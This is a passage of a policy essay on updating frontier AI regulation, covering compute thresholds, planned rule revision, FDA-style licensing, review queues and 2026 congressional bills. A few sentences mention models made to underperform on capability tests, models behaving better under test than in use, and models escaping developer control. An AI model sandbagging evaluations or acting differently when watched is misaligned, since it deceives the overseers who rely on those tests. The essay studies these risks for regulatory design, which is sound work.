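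Officials could also write rules for the models they expect. On the slowest timetable, they would aim 35 points beyond the frontier they had studied. If growth held at 14 points a year, the rule would take effect 14 points ahead of the frontier and expire 14 points behind it. At 28 points a year, it would take effect 7 points behind and expire 63 points behind. If growth fell back to 8 points a year, roughly its rate before 2024, the rule would still be 7 points ahead when it expired. Companies would then have spent two years meeting requirements for models that nobody had built.

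Some parts of a law rarely need updating as AI improves. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for instance, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, a rule that works about as well for a strong model as for a weak one. Numerical thresholds and lists of required tests go out of date, so it makes sense to put them in a separate schedule that an agency can revise quickly without changing the rest of the statute.

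### Planned adaptation

American agencies have promised for decades to keep their old rules up to date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined how often they had done so. A programme counts as planned adaptation if officials commit in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and someone works systematically to gather new evidence for them. Of 32 reported programmes, mostly in environment, health and safety, only five qualified, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

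Six of the others were policy statements promising a review every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had carried one out. In a few cases, officials changed or scrapped rules without collecting evidence of the rules' effects. The road safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

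McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons for the resistance to revising rules. Officials find it hard to enforce a rule that they may soon soften, and a reversal can look like weakness. Some said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that disrupts their plans. Where planned adaptation exists, the pressure for it came mostly from outside the agency, often from Congress.

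In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. A scheduled review also gives scientists and their funders a reason to study the question, which they lack if everyone regards the decision as final. For AI, evaluators would know from a published review date which tests to have ready, and by when. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) covers later attempts to apply the idea to faster-moving fields, including self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

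The nutrition reviews show how much regular revision depends on funding. An expert panel updated the human standards about every five years while the National Institutes of Health provided core funding. That funding ended in 1995, and afterwards the panel had to find sponsors for each review, including nine for its 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this weakness by charging each large developer a share of the cost of running the law.

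### The five-year air quality reviews

The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Staff in the EPA's research office summarise the science on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks their work. Policy officials wait for that check before considering whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

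The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered them. According to its own records, it revised the limits on particulate matter (fine dust and soot) in 1987, 1997 and 2006, at intervals of nine or ten years instead of five.

The reviews still changed both the numerical limits and the kind of particles the EPA regulated. The EPA first measured the total amount of suspended particles. When studies linked illness more closely to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the upcoming reviews. McCray and colleagues doubt that the EPA would have redefined the problem as quickly without a fixed sequence of reviews.

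They also suggest that a longer cycle might be adequate for air pollution, given the pace of the science, but AI changes too quickly for the same reasoning to apply. If the two-year interval in the slowest timetable slipped to four, as the particulate reviews roughly did, the gap would reach 77 points instead of 49. A deadline that a court can enforce is still much better than a promise. The EPA's reviews came late but did happen, while the researchers could find no trace of the six review cycles in the policy statements.

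### What should reopen a rule

A fixed review date lets companies and researchers plan, but it doesn't help if a dangerous capability appears a month after the review. In aviation, accidents prompt reviews instead. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps investigators ready to travel to civil air accidents, find the cause and recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics had accused the FAA, among others, of resisting the board's advice. According to a Congressional Research Service report that McCray and colleagues cite, the board has made well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

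An AI regulator can't rely on accidents in the same way, since the first serious one might be far worse than a plane crash. It would also need to investigate near misses, as the NTSB does, and to treat certain measurements, such as a confirmed change in the growth of the ECI, as triggers for reviewing its rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes combining a review every three or six months with conditions agreed in advance that automatically tighten access or suspend a model's use. The combination is sensible in principle, but the paper doesn't test it empirically.

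Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review the law, but a useful protection may lapse if they can't agree. The US statute behind export controls expired in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls in place under emergency powers that they had to renew annually. A sunset is probably safer when it applies to a single numerical threshold and has a default. For example, a stricter threshold could take effect if the regulator doesn't renew the current one on time.

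Scheduled reviews, triggers and sunset clauses determine when a revision starts. Delegation shortens the time it takes, because legislators fix the purpose of a rule and let an agency change the details without a new statute. The usual objection is that unelected officials then decide whom the law covers, often under pressure from the companies concerned. Legislators can require advance notice of changes or keep a veto, but both add time.

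### How the US kept raising its limits on computer exports

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers, largely to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. It measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and set different limits for different groups of countries. For the group that included China, India and Russia, Commerce Department regulations and White House announcements gave these limits for civilian buyers:

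| Date of regulation or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers faced a lower limit, initially 2,000, until the government merged the two in 2000.

The civilian limit did not change for three and a half years, while ordinary business computers caught up with it. The government then raised it five times in 30 months, to 27 times its original level. Congress had made quick changes harder with a 1997 defence act, which required the president to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government. That wait was nearly as long as the time between the increases of 2000, and Congress cut it to 60 days that autumn.

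Raising the limit didn't fix the underlying problem. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective because buyers could exceed the limit by linking many uncontrolled machines. It also judged MTOPS an outdated measure. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", a count of high-precision calculations per second, weighted by processor type. The new limit started at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and had risen to 29 trillion by late 2018.

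The power to change the number was useful, but the government also needed the power to change what it was counting, which it didn't do until more than five years after the audit. This history is a poor guide to whether an AI threshold should rise or fall. Export officials raised their limit because there was little point in controlling machines that anyone could buy, but an AI model doesn't become harmless when many companies can build one like it.

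### What a fixed compute threshold misses

AI laws also count operations, but they count the total used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used 10^26 for its reporting duties, and California and Illinois adopted the same figure.

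*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical advantages of basing thresholds on training compute. Developers can estimate this compute before training begins, the methods for measuring it are fairly well established, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure. But training compute is a weak guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how customers use the model. Developers also increasingly improve results by using more compute when a model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

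Better methods create a larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Consider a model that needs exactly 10^26 operations today:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

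After two years, a developer could build an equally capable model with one thirty-sixth of the compute, well below the law's threshold. The EU's lower threshold delays this problem by only about 15 months. The developer could also use just under 10^26 operations to build a model that would take about 3.6 × 10^27 operations today.

The sixfold figure averages many improvements, some of which may work only in large training runs, so it could be far off for a particular model. But even a threefold gain each year would compound to a ninefold gain after two years.

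Developers' training budgets are growing at the same time, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year. The threshold can therefore cover more models than legislators intended and still miss dangerous ones. To keep it current, legislators who want to cover only the few most advanced models need to raise it as training runs grow, while those who want to cover every model above a given level of danger need to lower it.

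The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition of frontier AI should move with the frontier, and warns that too broad a category would burden relatively benign models. A moving definition is reasonable for expensive duties that only large companies can meet. But it is a bad way to deal with a specific hazard, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, however many stronger models have appeared.

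In the findings of California's law, the Legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. But the law's procedure for updating the definition of a frontier model is meant only to keep that definition matched to models at the frontier, so officials who follow it will tend to raise the threshold.

### Who can change the number

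The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware require it. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Drafting adds more time, so L can hardly be less than six months, but no new law is needed. The Commission can also consider test results or the number of business users as well as compute, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold.

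AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws that three American states have passed. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but they give officials quite different powers to keep the law current.

In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Under the statute, it should favour definitions that are simple, can be verified by outsiders and let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. These criteria are close to those Bommasani and colleagues recommended for choosing a threshold. The department can only advise, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Legislature must adopt any update.

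California twice considered a stronger approach, in which state officials would update the law's coverage themselves. *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year. Early drafts of the 2025 law gave the Attorney General power to adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

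This choice adds considerable lag. Ordinary California statutes take effect in the January after they pass, so advice delivered in January 2027 would not normally change the threshold before January 2028, 27 months after the governor signed the law. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 56-fold by then.

Illinois will be even slower. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends, but the first is not due until January 2029. In both states, officials could study the problem every year without changing the threshold, much as the road safety agency conducted studies without changing its rules.

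New York gives rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This could make detailed requirements much quicker to update once the law takes effect in January 2027. But unless a statute allows it, such an office can't change a number that legislators wrote into the law, such as the $500 million revenue test in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow the same general approach, so other states may copy the revision clauses too.

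### Choosing a threshold that developers can't easily avoid

A fixed compute threshold is the easiest kind to understand and plan around. But a developer can easily stay under it by stopping training just short of the limit, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. California and Illinois count later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one training run into several stages. Distillation is harder to address because regulators must decide how much of the larger model's compute to count towards the smaller one.

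An indexed threshold changes by a formula set in advance. If officials lowered a threshold of 10^26 by a factor of six each year, it would keep covering roughly the same level of capability. But in a little over three years, the threshold would fall to the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the law would reach many universities and small companies. Developers could rush to finish training before each reduction. They would also have reason to dispute the efficiency estimate behind the formula, since a small change in the yearly rate compounds quickly.

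With a frontier-relative threshold, the law covers models within a set distance of the best one, say 14 ECI points. This keeps the number of covered models manageable without anyone having to revise a figure. At today's growth rate, though, a record-setting model would no longer be covered after a year, even though it would be as capable as before. A company could also free its ordinary products from regulation sooner by tuning a showcase model to the benchmarks, which would raise the measured frontier. Developers would struggle to predict whether the law would cover them, because that would depend on what their rivals released.

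Capability-based thresholds come closest to what legislators care about. The law applies when a model can do something specific, such as carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. The main drawback is that nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of its training is done, which is too late to influence the choice of training data or to protect the model from theft during the early stages. Developers can also make a model look less capable by testing it without its best tools or training it to do badly on the relevant questions. An evaluator with secret tests and full access to the model can make this harder, but can't rule it out.

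Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination. This seems right. The compute threshold can be quite low if crossing it triggers only a short notification and a set of tests, with heavier duties depending on the results. A developer who stays just under the threshold should still face tests if an outside evaluator has good evidence of a dangerous capability. Developers also shouldn't have the final say on whether the law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy that left this decision to the companies concerned, an arrangement that can let widespread non-compliance go unnoticed.

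Revising the compute threshold every year, through a three-month process, is a demanding but realistic target. The regulator would need delegated power to change both the threshold and the metric, and outside scientists should publish their assessment before officials decide. Companies and the public should be able to go to court if the regulator misses the deadline. A new compute threshold should apply only to training that begins after its publication, so that developers know which threshold applies before they commit the money. Capability tests should apply to every model from the day the regulator adopts them, including models already in training.

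## Licensing models before release

Licensing is the heaviest duty that crossing a threshold can bring, because the company must wait for an authority's permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for something like this in 2023, proposing a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints his testimony. People who make such proposals usually have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. It has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938, long enough to show the burdens of licensing and where it goes wrong.

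### How a drug reaches the market

A company with a promising molecule first tests it on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the trials may start. Phase I trials mainly test for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in increasingly large groups of patients.

The company then submits its application, an enormous file covering the trials, the manufacturing process and the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the file is complete enough to review. Its specialists then normally aim to finish within ten months, or six for a drug that promises a major improvement. They reanalyse the trial data, inspect factories and sometimes consult a panel of outside experts. The agency then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter explaining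 what is wrong. Approval often comes with an order to run more studies.

A company can pass the first of these gates if the FDA doesn't respond, but it needs approval to pass the last. Before 1962, it didn't need approval at the last gate either, and could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA stepped in. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. An AI law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If developers may then release the model, an agency with too few reviewers could let models through without a full review.

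Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system approval regulation and define it by the regulator's power to make a company run tests and its power to decide from the results whether the company may proceed. Each power supports the other. Companies follow the FDA's rules for running trials because they need the results to win approval. Most of the cost to companies comes from the trials, not from the wait for a decision.

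The veto also affects how companies behave between applications. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it needs a good reputation with the regulators who will review the next one. AI developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace drugs, so this incentive should be stronger for them.

### Two errors, unequal blame

The agency can approve a harmful product, or it can refuse or delay a good one. Let p be the chance that a product is harmful, H the damage if it is, and B the benefit if it isn't. Approval is worthwhile if pH is smaller than (1 − p)B, which is the same as:

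p < B / (B + H)

If the possible damage is four times the benefit, the agency should approve any product with less than a 20% chance of being harmful. Suppose officials give the damage five times as much weight as they should, because the public blames them for harmful approvals and seldom hears about the victims of delay. They then act as if the damage were 20 times the benefit, and the cut-off falls to about 5%. The agency rejects every product with a 5% to 20% chance of being harmful, although the public would gain from them.

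The people harmed by delay are sometimes visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up. In AI, the losers from delay are large companies that know what each month costs them and employ lobbyists to argue their case. An AI regulator might therefore face less one-sided pressure toward caution than the FDA does, or even more pressure to approve models quickly than to delay them.

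Some of the caution that looks excessive for a drug is reasonable for a frontier model. If the harm from the worst plausible outcome is 99 times as large as the benefit, a regulator should license a model only if its chance of disaster is below 1%. But nobody can say whether a given model is above or below that threshold.

### What fees and deadlines did

In the 1980s, drug companies commonly waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on an application. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge them for reviews and spend the money on hiring reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets of deciding on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and 90% of priority applications within six.

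The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.5% of the new drugs approved in the first eight years of fees, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. With so few withdrawals in either period, the difference could easily be due to chance.

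Averages can hide what happens close to a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked there in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2008. They found that approvals had bunched up in the last weeks before the target date once the deadlines came in. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and counted what went wrong later:

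| Later event | Odds compared with other approvals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

These are the figures as first published, and their intervals are very wide because they are based on few drugs. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and did not support the conclusion. The researchers corrected their data and stood by the finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

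Hard cases might take longer, leaving the risky drugs still under review as the deadline approaches. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, where one would expect many hard cases too. The evidence is suggestive, and it fits most people's experience of working to a deadline.

An AI agency would need deadlines, since a developer can't plan around an open-ended review. It could reduce the rush to meet them by letting reviewers pause the deadline when a developer leaves out evidence, and by publishing a comparison of later incidents involving models approved at the last minute and those involving other models. It should also be careful about charging developers fees. AI Now Institute accepts that fees give the FDA enough money for reviews, but objects that the FDA must regularly present its budgets to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage. A levy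 set by statute would raise the same money without negotiation with the companies.

### Where the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that people rarely notice. The clearest is that a drug stays the same. Patients in the trial take the same molecule that pharmacies later sell, so evidence from thousands of patients can be combined. By contrast, a company can change an AI model with further training, and a customer can change what it does by connecting it to new tools. Either can alter the risk, so regulators would have to decide when a changed model needs a new licence.

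A second condition is that reviewers know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so toxicologists have spent decades measuring liver damage. Drug reviewers also have large samples. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. By the same rule, ordinary testing can prove little about rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 100 million leads to a catastrophe, testers would need about 300 million trouble-free conversations, and even then the estimate would hold only if attackers behaved like typical users.

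People can describe some AI harms but can't estimate how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell worry even more about harms that nobody has thought of. They compare red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave better when it is being tested than it does in use.

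The third weakness is that AI risk spreads. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and a drug that fails its trials goes unused. A model that fails its tests remains on the company's servers, where thieves can copy it and staff may already be using it. A decision about release comes too late to prevent either. If a laboratory in a country with weaker rules builds a similar model, the harm can cross borders, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international requirements matter far more for AI than for medicine.

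They also doubt that regulators can learn enough about what companies are doing. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise. Companies committed to 85 studies when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. Banking supervisors do better, but with a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of US government bank examiners at over 60,000.

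This last objection has weakened since 2024. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that a small outside team can examine a company's records on unreleased models if the company agrees. The main thing still missing is the legal power to require this access. The problem of unknown harms is still about as hard as it was.

### What to keep from drug regulation

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an FDA for AI, and they point out that the FDA gained its own powers gradually. Under the law of 1906, federal officials could act against a medicine only after it went on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Each change followed a crisis and came when the science of testing had improved enough to make the new rule workable. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn how to run a stricter system by starting with lighter AI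 rules, such as registration and incident reports.

Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and at 14 ECI points a year AI would gain 140 points in a decade. Carpenter and Ezell also admit that the worst risks might strike before the learning is finished. A regulator could still save time as the FDA now does with many drugs, by basing approval on surrogate endpoints. These are early measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size in place of survival. A test of whether a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure is also a surrogate. Researchers should check such tests against real incidents, because a poor surrogate gives false confidence.

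The AI Now Institute argues instead that the FDA's greatest achievement is information. Nobody knew much about how most drugs worked until companies had to find out in order to sell them. The same might happen with AI if release depended on evidence. The institute says regulators may have the most power to intervene before a product is sold, because a company will do almost anything reasonable to get to market. It finds the FDA's record much weaker after that point. Doctors can also decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, but AI has few comparable safeguards.

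The institute also says that approval suits finished applications better than general-purpose models, because only an application has a definite use in which to test it. That makes sense for software that reads X-rays but is less helpful for hacking or biological weapons, where the danger comes from the underlying model, whatever product a company builds on it. A licensing scheme that excluded general-purpose models would therefore not cover the hazards that make people want licensing.

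### How long the queue would be

Licensing every model would take a lot of staff. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, it would release about 30 models a year. If each review took ten months, the FDA's target, a regulator would have about 25 reviews open at once for this developer alone (30 applications a year × 10/12 of a year).

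A 75-day review is more realistic for AI and is close to the eleven weeks that METR spent on Anthropic. It would leave about six reviews open. The table also shows the load if five developers released models at this pace. It assumes that each open review occupies six specialists, who cost $300,000 a year each:

| Review length | Open reviews, one developer | Specialists | Open reviews, five developers | Specialists | Yearly cost, five developers |
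|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 25 | 150 | 125 | 750 | $225 million |
| 75 days | 6 | 37 | 31 | 185 | $55 million |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing centre, has an appropriation of $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). A draft bill from June would have authorised $100 million. On these assumptions, the present budget would cover 75-day reviews for one busy developer, and $100 million would cover them for all five, but not ten-month reviews. The bill would also have let CAISI pay experts more than the normal government scale, which may matter as much as the total budget.

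Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that a reviewer is always free when an application arrives. In the simplest model of a queue, one team takes one application at a time, and both arrivals and review lengths vary randomly. The average wait before a review starts is the average review length multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the team is busy. With 75-day reviews, applicants wait an average of 75 days if the team is busy half the time, 300 days if it is busy 80% of the time, and almost two years if it is busy 90% of the time. Waits would be much shorter if several teams shared one queue, but a licensing agency would still need reviewers who are sometimes idle, and legislators rarely like paying for idle staff.

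The easiest way to reduce the agency's workload is to review fewer models. Only seven or eight a year set a new record on the ECI. If the agency fully reviewed only those, it would have fewer than two reviews open at a time if each took 75 days, and about six or seven if each took ten months. A short screening test could identify other models that need attention, such as those a company has trained specially for biology or whose safeguards it has removed.

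### Licensing the developer

The agency could license the company instead of the model, much as governments license banks. A bank with a charter can make loans without asking permission for each one, but it must report hundreds of figures to its supervisors every quarter, and examiners inspect its books. To get a license, an AI developer would have to show that it can test its models properly, protect them from theft and respond to incidents. It could then release models without waiting for approval, as long as it met the conditions of its license.

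If the regulator licensed companies instead of individual models, its workload would depend on the number of companies, which changes slowly. The licence could also cover security during training and the use of models inside the company, which approval at release misses. Over several years, the regulator would learn how each company works, whereas a reviewer of individual models might start almost from scratch each time.

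Licensing companies has a weakness, since a good company can still build a dangerous model. Revoking the licence may also be too severe a penalty to use. If millions of people and much of the economy depended on a developer, officials would hesitate to shut it down over one release, and the company would know that. So the licence needs smaller sanctions, such as fines or a hold on a single model.

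A combination of licensing developers and approving some models individually looks most workable. Every frontier developer would hold a licence and notify the agency of each model, but only a model that went well beyond what the agency had examined would need separate approval. The agency could then reserve its scarce specialists for models that could bring new dangers. Because AI improves steadily, the agency could also estimate roughly when the next such model will arrive.

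### The proposals before Congress

In early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in front of it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what has to happen before a model comes out. The table sets them beside the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June:

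| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who decides | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator | A government order; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Binding safety standards and a power to block |
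| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an outside evaluator | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Fines, a ban on the developer's further models, limits on models already in use |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these proposals that amounts to full licensing. Under it, a model stays unreleased if the evidence about it is poor. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement in at least one respect, because developers don't know the present rules. In August, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model was too risky to release.

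The FRONTIER Act has changed most since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a system built on disclosure. Developers would publish a report on each new model by the time they deployed it, and covered companies would be independently audited every year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Commerce Secretary could also order a company to suspend a model, even one used only by its own staff. Trahan's revision drops the original limits on state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. This approach takes developers the least time, but the regulator would have to find and act on the danger, whereas under licensing the developer has to show that the model is safe.

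The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model both before a company used it internally and before release. This addresses Carpenter and Ezell's point that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. CAISI could also enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow in capability, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

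That power would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for the frontier to advance about 21 ECI points. The delay is partly practical, because the government must hire evaluators before it can put them into companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluation methods and qualified assessors will take years to build, so if Congress displaces state laws first, there may be a period with no working rules. The three current bills mostly avoid this problem because they leave stronger state laws in place.

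### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and let an outside evaluator review it.

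The framework lists options for blocking models without choosing between them. An agency could act if a company skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, the agency could act only on these grounds, not on its own view of the risk. Under another, it would have to sue and let a court impose the remedy, with temporary measures for imminent dangers.

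These limits protect developers from an official with a grudge, a real concern when a government can decide which company's product reaches the market. But if the developer and its evaluator both miss a hazard and a government laboratory finds it, an agency bound by the first option could do nothing. The timing is also a problem, because the finding of catastrophic risk concerns models "as deployed" and the main ban applies to the developer's *further* models. The framework allows limits on a model already in use only in extreme cases. This is closer to licensing the developer after deployment than to approving a model in advance.

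In October Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill, and Politico obtained a copy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's test for blocking a model is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

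The draft's test is badly suited to decisions about release, mainly because it requires an "imminent" risk. In the June framework, that word applied only to emergency measures before a court had ruled. A model that nobody outside the company has used will seldom pose an imminent risk, even if it would pose a grave one a month after release.

### Delay, entrenchment and foreign competition

The most common objection to licensing is that it slows everything down. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, call an FDA for algorithms "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". With AI improving by 14 ECI points a year, a ten-month review would hold each model back by about 12 points, and a 75-day review by about three. The agency can shorten the delay further by testing versions of a model while the developer is still finishing it, much as the FDA sees trial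 results at roughly the same time as the company does. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, because delaying them would prolong the danger that the review is meant to prevent.

The charge that licensing protects large firms is harder to answer. AI Now Institute, which is broadly sympathetic to the FDA, calls FDA regulation a clear example of rules that hinder competition. On the staffing assumptions above, a 75-day review costs about $370,000. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research could have 30 models reviewed for about 1% of that amount, but a single review would take more than 7% of a company's $5 million budget. Established companies would also have staff who know the reviewers and a record the reviewers trust.

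Exempting small developers deals with most of this, and both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act scale their duties to the size of the company. But as training gets cheaper, a small company will eventually be able to build a model as dangerous as today's best. The government could then pay for that company's review. The $370,000 cost is small compared with the harm of exempting a dangerous model or driving a promising competitor out of business.

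Companies also worry about secrecy. NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call (2026) that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. The FDA has handled confidential files from competing drug companies for decades, so the concern is more a reason for strong security and staff rules than an argument against review. However, an AI licensing agency would hold information worth stealing about every leading developer.

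Foreign competition is the objection with the most force in Washington. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among policymakers' concerns that heavy requirements might weaken the United States against its rivals. Carpenter and Ezell agree that laboratories may move to places with lighter rules. In medicine, though, European countries long approved drugs on weaker evidence than the FDA required, then tightened their standards until many observers thought them stricter than the FDA's. A licence can also be required for every model sold in the country, so a company that moved its laboratory abroad would still need one to sell there. The senators who wrote to the administration in August argued that clear standards would help American companies by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted models.

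A national licence does not stop someone from downloading an unlicensed model published by a foreign company. Regulators can seize a drug shipment at the border, but they have no practical way to keep out a file. A licence can control what the biggest domestic companies release, which in 2026 includes the most capable public models. It can therefore delay public access to new capabilities by roughly the lead those companies have over foreign developers whose models anyone can copy. Governments would have to use that time to reach agreements with other countries and prepare defences against the attacks they expect.

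## Deciding when an updated model needs a new review

A licence covers the model that the agency examined, but developers usually update a model before long. Most regulators save their reviewers' time by exempting small changes. If AI improves steadily, nearly all changes are small, so this exemption would cover nearly every update.

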